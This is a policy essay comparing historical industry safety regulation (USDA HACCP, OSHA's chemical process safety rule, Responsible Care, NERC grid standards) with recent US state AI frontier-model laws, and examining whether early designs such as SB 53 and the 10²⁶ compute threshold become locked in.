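Michael Williams and Eric Ebel estimated the rule's effects in broiler chickens. According to the NCC Washington Report (2012), a chicken industry newsletter, the share of contaminated carcasses fell by 56 percent between 1995 and 2000, but by only another 13 percent from 2000 to 2007. Williams and Ebel estimated that there were about 190,000 fewer illnesses a year by 2000. The USDA Economic Research Service repeats that figure and describes the rule's short-term effect as substantial, "but with little further effect".

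The drop in contamination is large enough to take seriously, but the illness figure is weaker. Williams and Ebel estimated the 190,000 fewer patients with a model that combined disease surveillance and industry surveys. They also worked for FSIS, according to Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012), so they were evaluating their own agency's rule. Their comparison starts in 1995, but the first plants didn't have to follow HACCP until January 1998. Commenters had told FSIS that many larger plants were already using it, so some of the improvement may have happened while HACCP was still voluntary.

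Critics later pointed out that *Salmonella* in chickens had fallen by about 60 percent without any change in the overall rate of human salmonellosis. According to WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness*, FSIS replied that a rise in infections from other foods could hide a fall in those from chicken. The reply is plausible, but it also means national illness figures can't confirm the estimate. Better detection also complicates the picture. An FDA official told NASA that known *Salmonella* outbreaks generally became more frequent between the early to mid-1990s and the early 2000s, while the number of confirmed cases in them fell.

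The effect of company plans is even harder to separate from that of the government's limits. FSIS phased in the rule by plant size, starting with plants of 500 or more employees in 1998 and reaching those with fewer than ten in 2000. Each group had to adopt HACCP and meet the *Salmonella* limits on the same day, so comparing large plants with small ones not yet under the rule would show only the combined effect.

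In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some company plans overlooked real hazards, including *Salmonella*, and that most of the plants it examined repeatedly broke their plans without correcting the problem. FSIS was slow to act, sometimes taking up to nine months to send a warning letter. Contamination had fallen anyway, which suggests that the quality of the written plans was not the main cause. Government testing may have mattered more, since it gave managers a number to improve, though this is inferred rather than measured.

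The limits may also help explain why progress slowed. FSIS had set them at the industry's old average, so once contamination had halved, an ordinary chicken plant could pass almost every time, and the test gave it little reason to improve further. FSIS said in 1996 that it would repeat its surveys and adjust the limits, but it didn't announce tougher limits for chicken until May 2010.

The rule covered about 6,500 federally inspected plants and 2,550 inspected by states, and FSIS later found that slaughterhouses had made "significant investments" to comply, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *FSIS Completes Review of PR/HACCP Systems Final Rule*. Cost was a main objection to the proposal, especially for the smallest plants, because even a business with eight employees needs someone who can analyse hazards. FSIS gave the smallest plants three and a half years to prepare. They produced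 less than 2 percent of the country's meat and poultry, so the delay did little to reduce safety. A General Mills executive told NASA that HACCP costs far less than a recall, but General Mills can spread the expense over far more food than a local butcher can.

### Supreme Beef v. USDA

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground meat, introduced its HACCP plan in June 1998. FSIS began testing that November and found *Salmonella* in 47 percent of the samples, against a limit of 7.5 percent. The figure in the second set of tests was 20.8 percent, although the company said its own parallel tests had shown exactly 7.5 percent. By October 1999 Supreme was about to fail a third time, and FSIS prepared to withdraw its inspectors. Nobody can legally sell meat that hasn't passed inspection, so their withdrawal would have shut the plant. Supreme sued on the day the inspectors were due to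 leave.

The company argued that the bacteria had arrived in the beef trimmings it bought, and a federal appeals court ruled in its favour in December 2001. In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. versus United States Department of Agriculture*, Judge Higginbotham (2001) relied on the wording of the meat inspection law, which lets the department act against insanitary conditions in which meat "may have been rendered injurious to health". The judge wrote that "rendered" implies that something happens to the meat inside the plant, but FSIS tested only the finished product and so also penalised the plant for bacteria already in the meat it had bought. The judge also found that *Salmonella* by itself did not make raw meat illegal, since normal cooking kills it.

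The court left intact the duty to have a HACCP plan. It also accepted an earlier decision that let the FDA make fish smokers heat their product to control botulism, because the heating took place in the plant. The department could therefore still regulate the process, and it continued to test for *Salmonella* and enforce HACCP. But it had lost its main penalty for a bad result. According to Food Processing's *Regulatory Issues*, it could no longer close a plant solely for failing the *Salmonella* test, at least in the states under that court.

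The department had more success with another test of results. It treats raw ground beef as illegal to sell if the meat contains any detectable *E. coli* O157:H7, the strain behind the 1993 outbreak. An industry group challenged the department's plan to test for the strain, but a court let the testing go ahead, in a ruling that the lawyer Marler reproduces in *My Favorite Case*. The legal basis for the two tests mattered more than their scientific quality. If legislators want an AI regulator to act on how a model performs, and not just on whether its developer followed a plan, they should say so in the statute. Otherwise a company that adapts someone else's model could use Supreme's defence and argue that the dangerous ability was already there when it got the model.

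### The law of 2011

The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 extended the planning duty to the remaining food producers that have to register with the FDA. It doesn't use the name HACCP, but an FDA adviser described it to NASA as "HACCP on steroids". Importers must also verify that their foreign suppliers meet the requirements. All the major American producers already had similar systems, and many required their suppliers to have them too, so the law mattered most for companies that had never adopted the method. It began to apply to the last of these companies in 2018, 59 years after Pillsbury began making food for astronauts.

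## Chemical plants and power grids: standards made binding after disasters

Chemical companies and electric utilities, like food companies, wrote safety standards before the law required any. Congress ordered binding standards for chemical plants in 1990, six years after the Bhopal disaster, and for the power grid in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people. Both sets of rules borrowed heavily from the industries' own standards. Regulators have revised the grid standards many times, but the chemical rule still relies on a list of substances that regulators drew up in 1992, partly from a 1975 document.

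### From Bhopal to a federal rule

In December 1984 methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed more than 2,000 people. The American chemical industry responded by writing guidance on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases caused by production processes going out of control. In 1985 the American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety to publish technical advice. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the main trade body, wrote a report on the subject and in 1989 launched Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt. The American Petroleum Institute (API) followed in 1990 with Recommended Practice 750, a more formal version of what many of its members already did.

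After Bhopal, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, found that its standards dealt mostly with everyday exposure to chemicals. In August 1985 a leak in Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people, and OSHA began special inspections of a small part of the industry, partly to see how companies prevented such releases. In its report, OSHA warned that detailed specifications "tend to freeze technology" and recommended regulating how companies manage their processes instead. *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) recounts this history in the preamble to OSHA's final rule.

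In October 1989, an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant near Houston killed 24 people. In July 1990, less than two weeks after another explosion killed 17 at an Arco plant, OSHA published a draft rule on chemical process safety. Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules* reported that many processing plants already followed many of the proposed practices, which would gain the force of federal law. That November, Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments, which gave OSHA a year to issue a rule and listed 14 elements the rule had to contain. OSHA issued the final rule in February 1992.

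### What OSHA took from industry

OSHA credits the rule's basic approach to Organization Resources Counselors (ORC), an industry consulting group. The rule requires a company to gather information about its chemicals and equipment, analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures, and train its staff and contractors. The company must also maintain critical equipment, review changes to the process before making them, investigate incidents, plan for emergencies and audit its own compliance. A witness from Oryx Energy told OSHA that the draft rule and Recommended Practice 750 were similar and that both would make workplaces safer.

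| Part of the rule | Source | What OSHA did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Managing hazards as one system | ORC's recommendations, with support from the CMA and API | Made the whole system compulsory |
| Flammable substances | Recommended Practice 750, which applied where a credible accident could release more than 5 tons of vapour | Covered any process with 10,000 pounds (5 tons) on site, with some exceptions |
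| Toxic chemicals | Lists from API, ORC, two states, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Europe and the World Bank | Compiled its own list and set a minimum quantity for each chemical |
| Highly reactive chemicals | Hazard ratings from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private standards body | Listed the chemicals with the two highest ratings |
| Consulting employees | Congress | Added a separate section to the final rule |

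OSHA changed the test for flammable substances because it needed one that inspectors could enforce. Under the API text, an engineer had to judge which accidents were credible, so whether a tank was covered could depend on the engineer's assumptions. API objected that the new test exaggerated the danger of crude oil, since only a small part of a spill evaporates at once, but OSHA kept it. A company can use a threshold that depends on expert judgment in its own policy, but a regulator may struggle to prove that anyone has crossed it, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research also shows.

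OSHA also used some results from the voluntary period to predict that the rule would cut injuries and illnesses from potentially catastrophic incidents by at least 80 percent within five years. Air Products and Chemicals had reported that a comprehensive programme cut accidents and injuries by up to 97.5 percent, while a less thorough programme at a power plant had achieved a 56 percent reduction. Companies with good results are more likely to report them, and ordinary accidents are an imperfect guide to rare disasters. Still, this was better evidence about outcomes than lawmakers in Sacramento or Albany had for AI safety frameworks.

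The Center for Chemical Process Safety had a smaller formal role. An appendix to the rule, reproduced by J. J. Keller, lists the center's guidelines as further reading, along with a CMA text and Recommended Practice 750. The appendix isn't binding, so engineers could improve their methods without waiting for OSHA to change the rule.

The rule also requires companies to investigate any incident that could have led to a major accident, even if nobody was hurt. California and New York require AI developers to report few incidents of this kind. But a chemical company may keep its findings to itself, so other companies and OSHA may never learn from them.

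### Whether Responsible Care worked

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the best-known test of the voluntary programme, followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Around 130 of these companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 did by 1996. The participants tended to be large and well known, and owned about a third of the facilities.

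King and Lenox measured pollution with the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database to which plants must report their emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. This let them compare companies that made different products.

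Responsible Care's members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and in the main analysis they also improved more slowly. The second result is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, although this method relied on only the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not make its members cut pollution faster. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but a company that joined would probably have improved about as much if it had stayed out.

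The programme gave members little reason to do more. Its codes listed over 100 management practices but set no required level of emissions. Companies assessed themselves, and the CMA had never expelled one for failing to comply. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, identified collective action problems in the programme. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that if self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others.

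In two 2013 studies covering 1988 to 2001, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger examined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme, but reduced the likelihood of accidents by more than two thirds. An explosion damages a company's own plant, whereas much of the harm from its pollution falls on neighbours, which may explain the difference. If so, AI companies should be more likely to keep voluntary promises to protect model weights, which are valuable to them, than promises to prevent misuse that mainly harms other people.

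Responsible Care did change. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a compulsory security programme now included third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme. The industry had responded to outsiders' evaluation of a voluntary scheme, much as the testbed argument predicts.

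But this happened about ten years after OSHA issued its rule. It was also possible only because a separate law required every large plant to publish its emissions, whether or not it belonged to Responsible Care. King and Lenox doubted that anyone could do a similar study in most other industries. AI developers publish nothing that can be compared as easily across companies.

*Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) compares Responsible Care, a voluntary programme, with the accident provisions of the Clean Air Act. Responsible Care requires managers to assess risks, write emergency plans and train employees, but prescribes no technology or level of safety. OSHA's rule takes much the same approach. Its main advantage over the voluntary codes is that it also binds companies that would never have joined, and OSHA can inspect and fine them.

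### A list that stopped growing

OSHA's rule covers processes that contain enough of a listed chemical, or a large quantity of flammable liquid or gas. Before the list became law, industry groups including the CMA and ORC warned that OSHA would find it hard to add chemicals later if it didn't publish a technical basis for choosing them. OSHA answered that it could consider how to add chemicals when the need arose. It also dropped a formula from the draft that would have automatically covered any newly developed chemical that was dangerous enough.

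The White House budget office had suggested that the rule expire after five years unless it significantly reduced accidents. OSHA objected that the rule would take five years to come fully into force, so it might expire before anyone could judge it. OSHA added that it could amend the rule if experience showed a need.

An explosion and fire at the Napp Technologies plant in New Jersey killed five workers in April 1995, and six unions asked OSHA for an emergency revision of its rule to cover more reactive chemicals. The CMA and API opposed any revision, arguing in February 1996 that it would cost a great deal, especially for small businesses, and achieve little. Both had supported the original rule, which resembled what many of their members already did.

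The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't write rules, then examined the problem. Its report *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) counted 167 serious accidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions between January 1980 and June 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. The chemicals were outside OSHA's rule in half of the 167 accidents and covered by it in 30 percent, and the CSB couldn't tell in the remaining 20 percent. Some of the accidents happened before 1992, so these figures measure the gap in coverage, not how many accidents a better rule would have prevented.

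The gap came mainly from OSHA's use of the NFPA ratings. OSHA took 38 highly reactive chemicals from the 1975 edition, which rated only 325 chemicals. The NFPA designed the ratings for emergency crews, and they describe how stable a substance is by itself. Many accidents happen because somebody mixes two substances that are fairly safe apart, or overheats one. Incompatible chemicals caused 36 percent of the accidents in the study, and only about 10 percent involved a chemical with one of the two highest ratings. The NFPA changed its list in 1991 and 1994 and later stopped updating it, but OSHA's copy stayed the same.

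Adding every chemical with a lower NFPA rating to the list, as the unions had proposed, would still have left out more than half of the chemicals in the study. The CSB instead recommended that OSHA cover dangerous combinations and process conditions, using objective criteria such as the heat a reaction gives off. It also wanted companies to examine reactive hazards explicitly in their hazard analyses. Many companies could have done this, because public literature already described the hazards in more than 90 percent of the accidents.

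The management duties have held up better than the list of chemicals. Once a plant's process is covered because of one chemical, the company must consider all the chemical hazards in that process, including reactions that OSHA never listed. OSHA can also act against other plants under a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, but it must show that the employer or its industry recognised the danger, often by citing an industry standard. The CSB found no such standard for managing reactive hazards, which left OSHA with less basis for enforcement.

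OSHA has been considering a revision for most of the time since. It put reactive chemicals on its agenda in May 2001 and withdrew them that December. After the CSB's study, the board's chair complained that OSHA hadn't indicated when it might decide, according to ISHN's *Chemical Safety Board irate at OSHA*. In April 2013 ammonium nitrate, which wasn't on OSHA's list, exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. That December, OSHA asked for public comments on changing the rule. The next steps were a review of the effects on small businesses, finished in August 2016, and a public meeting in October 2022, according to SAFTENG's *OSHA's progress in revising the PSM Standard*.

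J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) reported that OSHA moved the project to its long-term agenda in September 2025. According to Orr & Reno's *OSHA regulatory agenda 2026*, it was still there in 2026, so OSHA expected to take no regulatory action on it within 12 months. Thirty-one years after the explosion at Napp, the rule still doesn't cover the hazards the CSB described.

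OSHA did eventually follow a second recommendation, to collect better data on reactive accidents. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* says that OSHA has gathered such data since 2014, and the board closed the recommendation in 2021. Before OSHA began gathering the data, it could not tell whether reactive accidents were becoming rarer, let alone whether its rule had reduced them by 80 percent.

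### The power grid after 2003

Utilities founded NERC, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, in 1968, three years after a blackout in the Northeast. NERC wrote standards for running the grid but had no legal power to enforce them. By the late 1990s, an expert panel that NERC convened and an Energy Department task force had concluded that the standards should be mandatory. Power companies were starting to compete with one another, and a company that spent money on reliability couldn't count on its rivals to do the same. Congress considered bills to make the standards mandatory but didn't pass them.

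On August 14, 2003, high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. The alarm software in its control room had failed, so its operators didn't realise how serious the problem was. The blackout spread through eight states and Ontario. American and Canadian investigators found that companies had violated several of NERC's voluntary standards. FirstEnergy, for example, hadn't returned its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing a major line or warned neighbouring systems. The investigators' first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for violations.

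The blackout therefore gave Congress unusually direct evidence that a company had ignored existing standards for much of what went wrong. Legislators only had to work out how to make utilities comply, because the standards already covered what a utility should do in such an emergency.

Under the Energy Policy Act of 2005, an industry body drafts the standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether to make them binding. FERC must give "due weight" to the body's technical expertise, but it can return a standard it finds inadequate. It can also order the body to write or change a standard on a particular subject, although it can't write the text itself. FERC gave NERC the drafting role in 2006. Companies that broke a binding standard could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

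NERC submitted 107 standards for approval. In March 2007 FERC accepted 83 of them, which became binding that June, but ordered NERC to improve 56 of those. It left the other 24 pending until NERC supplied more information. FERC could put imperfect standards into force because it could order NERC to correct them. OSHA had told critics in 1992 that it could fix its list later, but only Congress or, in some circumstances, a court could make it do so.

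### Who can revise the rules, and how fast

| | Chemical plants | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes a revision | OSHA | NERC, normally with the approval of industry voters |
| Who can demand one | Anyone can petition, but OSHA can refuse | FERC can order one |
| Who makes it binding | OSHA, after public comments and often a hearing | FERC, after public comments |
| A quick revision | None to the list of chemicals | Physical security, about eight months from order to approval |
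| A slow revision | Reactive hazards, unresolved since 1995 | Cold weather, ten years from a major failure to approval |

The physical security standard shows how quickly the grid's system can work once FERC acts. In April 2013 gunmen damaged transformers at a substation in California. Nearly a year later, in March 2014, FERC decided that the voluntary response was inadequate and gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard in November. The process from order to approval took less time than OSHA's review of the effects on small businesses.

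The comparison is somewhat unfair to OSHA. Its rule covers many kinds of plants, including small ones, and the EPA also struggled to find a technically sound way to define reactive hazards. NERC deals with one interconnected system, and a utility that fails to protect its equipment can black out its competitors, so utilities have more reason than chemical companies to want each other regulated.

NERC's drafting role also gives the regulated companies a great deal of influence. A new standard normally needs a two-thirds majority in a weighted vote, in which utilities and other power companies hold most of the weight. They know far more about operating a grid than most officials do, but they also pay for any improvements they approve. The main check on their influence is FERC's power to order a standard, which works only if FERC uses it.

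In February 2011, cold weather shut down power plants across Texas and the Southwest. Federal and NERC staff investigated and recommended better preparation for winter, and NERC published voluntary guidance. FERC could have ordered a binding standard but didn't. In February 2021, another freeze caused much longer blackouts in Texas, and the storm killed more than 200 people there. FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather requirements that August, and they took effect in April 2023.

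## Whether early models lock in weak designs

OSHA's list of dangerous chemicals is still in force, three decades after accidents began to show that it leaves out important hazards. In 2023, Simeon Campos warned that AI policymakers might similarly write a weak company framework into law and get stuck with it. Three states have since passed laws that closely resemble one another and leave most safety decisions to developers. Lock-in could explain this pattern, but so could legislators copying a good design or opposition strong enough to block stricter laws.

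### Keyboards and inferior standards

Path dependence means that early choices affect which later choices are easy or possible. Lock-in is path dependence so strong that a worse design persists even though a better one is known.

The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the QWERTY layout to a machine of the early 1870s whose type bars jammed when a typist hit keys in quick succession. Its inventor rearranged the keys to reduce jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals soon offered typewriters that didn't jam and had more sensible keyboards. But touch typing arrived late in that decade and was taught on QWERTY from the start. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that employers had. Manufacturers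 could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists couldn't easily retrain, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY.

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur mathematically modeled technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them. He concluded that chance events can commit an economy to a path that is "not necessarily efficient" and is hard to leave.

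A standard can persist without being inferior. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separated three cases. An early choice may last and be as good as any other, like parting one's hair on the left. It may turn out worse than an alternative that nobody could have recognised as better at the time. Or people may keep a worse design even though they know of a better one and switching would be worth the cost. Only this last case is a real failure, and they argued that it is rare in markets because somebody can usually profit by fixing it. For example, the owner of a better technology can offer early users a discount and recover the money later.

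They also disputed the standard examples of lock-in. Sony's Betamax video recorder had a head start of about two years in the United States, but VHS overtook it within months because VHS could record for longer. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) points out that August Dvorak, who invented the main rival to the QWERTY keyboard, supervised the Navy study that found his layout superior.

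However, nobody owns a better statute, so nobody can sell it at a discount to the first legislatures that adopt it. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) used this difference to argue that path dependence is stronger in politics than in markets. Voters and officials struggle to tell which policy caused which result, politicians rarely plan far beyond the next election, and most political systems make it harder to change a rule than to keep it. Liebowitz and Margolis partly agree, writing that they were "less sanguine" about areas where law evolves from earlier law.

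### How an AI law could become hard to replace

Four sources of path dependence that Pierson took from Arthur's work on technology could affect AI law: high set-up costs, learning through use, the benefits of doing what others do, and expectations about which option will win.

A developer spends money up front to hire compliance staff and write the documents that California's SB 53 requires, and its staff get better at the work with practice. The company then has a reason to support copies of SB 53 elsewhere and to oppose laws with a different structure. It also saves money if every state requires the same document, which creates pressure for uniform law. Governor Hochul appealed to uniformity when she signed New York's version.

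Copying another state's law also saves legislators effort. A state with few technical staff can borrow definitions that lawyers elsewhere have already argued over, and New York even copied most of California's legislative findings. Legislators who expect Congress to adopt California's structure have another reason to choose it now.

Federal override works differently because it forbids alternatives instead of making them less attractive. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, warned in late 2025 that Congress could "lock in" a standard that can't keep up with the technology. California's legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year and can probably fix SB 53 if needed, whereas Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree on the change. ARI therefore wanted any federal law to let an agency adjust which models and developers the law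 covers. If Congress copied a light state law and barred states from going further, states could no longer test stricter alternatives.

### Twenty states and two designs

A small version of Arthur's model shows how the order of adoption can decide the outcome. Suppose that 20 states choose in turn between a strict law and a light one. Sixteen are strict states, which value a strict law at 10 and a light one at 7. The other four are lenient states, which value a light law at 10 and a strict one at 7. Each adoption of a design raises that design's value by 1 for every state that chooses later, because companies know how to comply and legislators have a text to copy. Each state picks the design it values more, and in a tie it picks the one it originally preferred.

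A strict state therefore switches once the light design leads by more than 3 adoptions. The table shows what happens if the four lenient states go first.

| Turn | Kind of state | Value of a strict law | Value of a light law | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lenient | 7 | 10 | Light |
| 4 | Lenient | 7 | 13 | Light |
| 5 | Strict | 10 | 11 | Light |
| 6 | Strict | 10 | 12 | Light |
| 20 | Strict | 10 | 26 | Light |

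All 20 states end up with the light law, although 16 of them would have preferred the strict one and no state made a mistake. If the strict states go first, all 20 end up with the strict law. The bonuses from earlier adopters add up to the same total either way, so the two outcomes differ only in how well they match the states' own preferences. Under the light law, 16 states each get 3 points less than they would under the strict law and four each get 3 points more, a net loss of 36.

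A single state can change the outcome. If only three lenient states go first and a strict state comes fourth, both designs are worth 10 to that state, and it picks the strict one. The next strict state then values the strict design at 11 and the light one at 10, and all the others follow.

Suppose the order is random and each new state is equally likely to be strict or lenient. Each design starts with an even chance of taking over. After one light law, the light design's chance rises to 5 in 8, and after three in a row, to 7 in 8. California, New York and Illinois have each adopted a law of broadly the same design.

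These odds depend on invented numbers. If each adoption added only 0.1, the light design would need a lead of more than 30 before a strict state switched to it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, noted that competing technologies can coexist if the benefits of wider adoption level off. In the example, if the benefit stopped growing after three adoptions, a light law would never be worth more than 10 to a strict state, so no strict state would switch.

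The benefits probably level off in AI law, since a legislator gains little from a tenth version of SB 53 to copy when three already exist. The legal designs also conflict less than keyboard layouts do. A developer that must hire an auditor in Illinois can still use the framework it wrote for California, whereas a typist who learns a new layout gets little use out of the old one. Much of the compliance work carries over to a stricter law, as long as that law adds duties instead of replacing them.

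### The pull of SB 53

CSIS cautiously suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". After California set a benchmark, New York's RAISE Act and a Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards it. Both now share SB 53's revenue threshold and mainly require disclosure.

The order of events fits this explanation for New York's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, which survived until Hochul asked for SB 53's wording. But some other provisions were dropped before there was a light law to copy. New York's bill had lost its audits and whistleblower protections by June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The power to shut a model down completely, one of the most disputed parts of California's vetoed SB 1047, is missing from all the newer state bills that CSIS examined, including New York's original one.

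### A number that outlived its source

The figure used to decide which models count as frontier models is a better candidate for lock-in. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the total number of calculations used to train a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws still use the threshold. According to CSIS, it remains the reference point for most state bills, and negotiators of the EU's AI Act also used it as a benchmark before settling on a lower figure.

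| Law or bill | Training threshold | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties, 10²³ for basic ones | The AI Office can designate smaller models |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ | Training cost of at least $100 million |
| New York's RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ | Computing cost above $100 million, or $5 million for smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model |
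| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
| New York's amendment and the Massachusetts bill | 10²⁶ | The same as SB 53 |
| Michigan's bill, not yet passed | None | $5 million of computing for the model and $100 million for all the developer's models over 12 months |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 | 10²⁶ | Revenue and AI spending, for the heavier duties |

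The tests in the last column have changed with almost every bill, while most American drafters have kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The European threshold of 10²⁵ covered about six times as many models in May 2026, when the research group Epoch AI counted three models above 10²⁶, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about 15 more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Epoch's count is probably too low, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used. Anthropic had no model among the three above 10²⁶, but it still wrote a compliance framework for SB 53.

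Computing power is also a poor guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly trained its R1 model for about $6 million, although its earlier experiments cost far more. Algorithms also improve, and Anthropic illustrates a normal year of progress as a threefold gain in their efficiency. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. A developer could then build an equally capable model without reaching even the EU's higher threshold.

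This is close to the kind of failure Liebowitz and Margolis would accept as real, because a better arrangement was already known. The EU can add a dangerous small model to its list directly. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have worked more slowly, by having the attorney general report such dangers to the legislature and propose responses. CSIS thinks other American lawmakers should consider reviving this kind of flexibility.

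The computing threshold's great advantage is that a developer can estimate its training operations in advance and an official can check the figure afterwards. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would track the risk better, but Anthropic's experience shows that people can argue for a long time about whether a model has reached one. Computing power makes sense as a first filter, as long as somebody can lower the threshold or add models that fall below it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would not let officials lower the threshold.

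### Stricter laws after lighter ones

Illinois is the clearest evidence against lock-in. California and New York had both adopted the Californian design without compulsory audits. The Illinois legislature started from the same design and added compulsory audits. Real legislatures can copy most of a text and strengthen part of it. The 20-state model excludes this option because it makes each legislature take one design or the other.

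Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules in the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Neither is law, so the bills show only that lawmakers can still draft such rules, but lock-in could make them harder to pass.

Companies have also kept changing their own frameworks. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund welcomed Anthropic's willingness to keep revising, because they think the industry shouldn't settle "prematurely" on one approach. A disclosure law allows such revisions, so it is unlikely to lock in weak frameworks, but as ARI complained, it also lets a company drop a useful commitment.

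Older state laws on limited liability companies, which shield their owners' personal assets, are also evidence against automatic lock-in. American states wrote these statutes one by one. Kobayashi and Ribstein (1996), in *Evolution and Spontaneous Uniformity*, found that the statutes became similar where uniformity was worth having, and that herd behaviour didn't explain the similarity. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard.

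The comparison is limited because the people an AI accident would harm don't choose which state's law the developer follows. Business owners can choose the state in which they form a company, so a state with a bad statute may lose customers. A legislature that protects potential accident victims poorly may not find out until an accident happens.

### Form, scope and stringency

Some parts of AI law are more locked in than others. Its basic form, in which a developer publishes a framework, follows it and reports serious incidents, is already well entrenched. All three state laws use it, the EU's Code of Practice has a similar structure, and even the outline of the SAFE AI Act keeps the frameworks while adding government standards. This path dependence is probably not harmful, because a regulator that sets binding standards still benefits from a document in which each company explains how it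 will meet them. The form would become a problem if lawmakers treated publication as a substitute for standards, but the federal bills show that some lawmakers don't.

Lock-in is most likely to do damage in how laws define the models, companies and incidents they cover. These definitions are easy to copy and dull to debate. The computing threshold has passed through several bills while its link to capability weakened. New York has also copied California's narrow definition of an incident, which probably left out OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act has a broader definition, so drafters can still depart from copied wording when an incident reveals its flaws. No small model has caused a comparable shock, which may be why the threshold has survived.

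Stringency, or how much safety the law demands, is low but doesn't look locked in. Illinois raised it within ten months of SB 53's signing, and two sponsors of the state laws soon asked Congress for binding standards. But no American legislature has yet enacted and kept a general ban on companies releasing dangerous models, and New York's lasted only eight days. It is too early to tell whether the light laws are a first step or the most that legislatures will accept.

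### Copying or opposition

The main rival explanation is that these laws are weak because AI companies and their trade groups opposed stronger ones. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before any state had a disclosure law to copy. Industry objections then shaped SB 53, and probably Hochul's decision to use its text in New York. Without SB 53, she might have negotiated an equally weak law or vetoed the bill. In that case, copying SB 53 did not weaken New York's law, and may be why the state has one.

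Opposition best explains why New York chose a light law, but copying California's text explains much of what the law contains. The amendment roughly halved the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe and, according to CSIS, added loss of control to the risks that the law covers. Both changes came from California's text and made the law broader, and it is hard to see why an opponent would have asked for either.

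The two causes can also reinforce each other. Pierson argued that a group with a small political advantage can use it to change the rules in its favour, and so gain a larger one. Once a light law exists, opponents of a stricter bill can make the obvious counter-offer of copying it. Companies that have complied with it can truthfully say that a different law would cost them more.

One way to tell whether opposition or lock-in keeps a provision weak is to see what happens after its opponents change their minds. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in. If the companies and trade groups that fought the bill stopped resisting a broader definition of an incident, and the legislature soon adopted one, opposition would have been the main obstacle. If California kept the narrow definition anyway, and other states kept copying it, lock-in would be the better explanation.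 OpenAI's change of mind alone isn't a clean test, because the rest of the industry may still object.

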